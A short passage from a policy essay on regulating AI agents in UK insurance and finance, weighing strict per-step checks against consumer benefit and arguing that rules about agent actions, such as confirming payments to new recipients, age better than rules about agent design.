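Strict rules would also disadvantage consumers. Insurance News' *AI agents to be ‘powerful gatekeepers’* reports an FCA finding that only 30% of UK adults hold life or income protection policies. The FCA thinks a personal agent could spot such gaps and explain the options. If every step needed a separate check, fewer people might use an agent, and some would remain without cover they need.

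The argument that agent-specific rules quickly become outdated is much weaker for rules about actions than for rules about designs. A requirement that a person confirm an agent's payments to new recipients would still make sense if agents no longer used language models, but a definition of "agent" or a scale of autonomy could be outdated within a year.

Technology-neutral rules can also become outdated, because they contain assumptions about how people behave. Insurance law, for example, assumes that a person answers the insurer's questions. Lawmakers could correct for this without mentioning AI by requiring insurers to show customers the answers that affect their cover before the contract binds them. This would take the driver a minute or two a year and give them a good chance of spotting the wrong answer about commuting.
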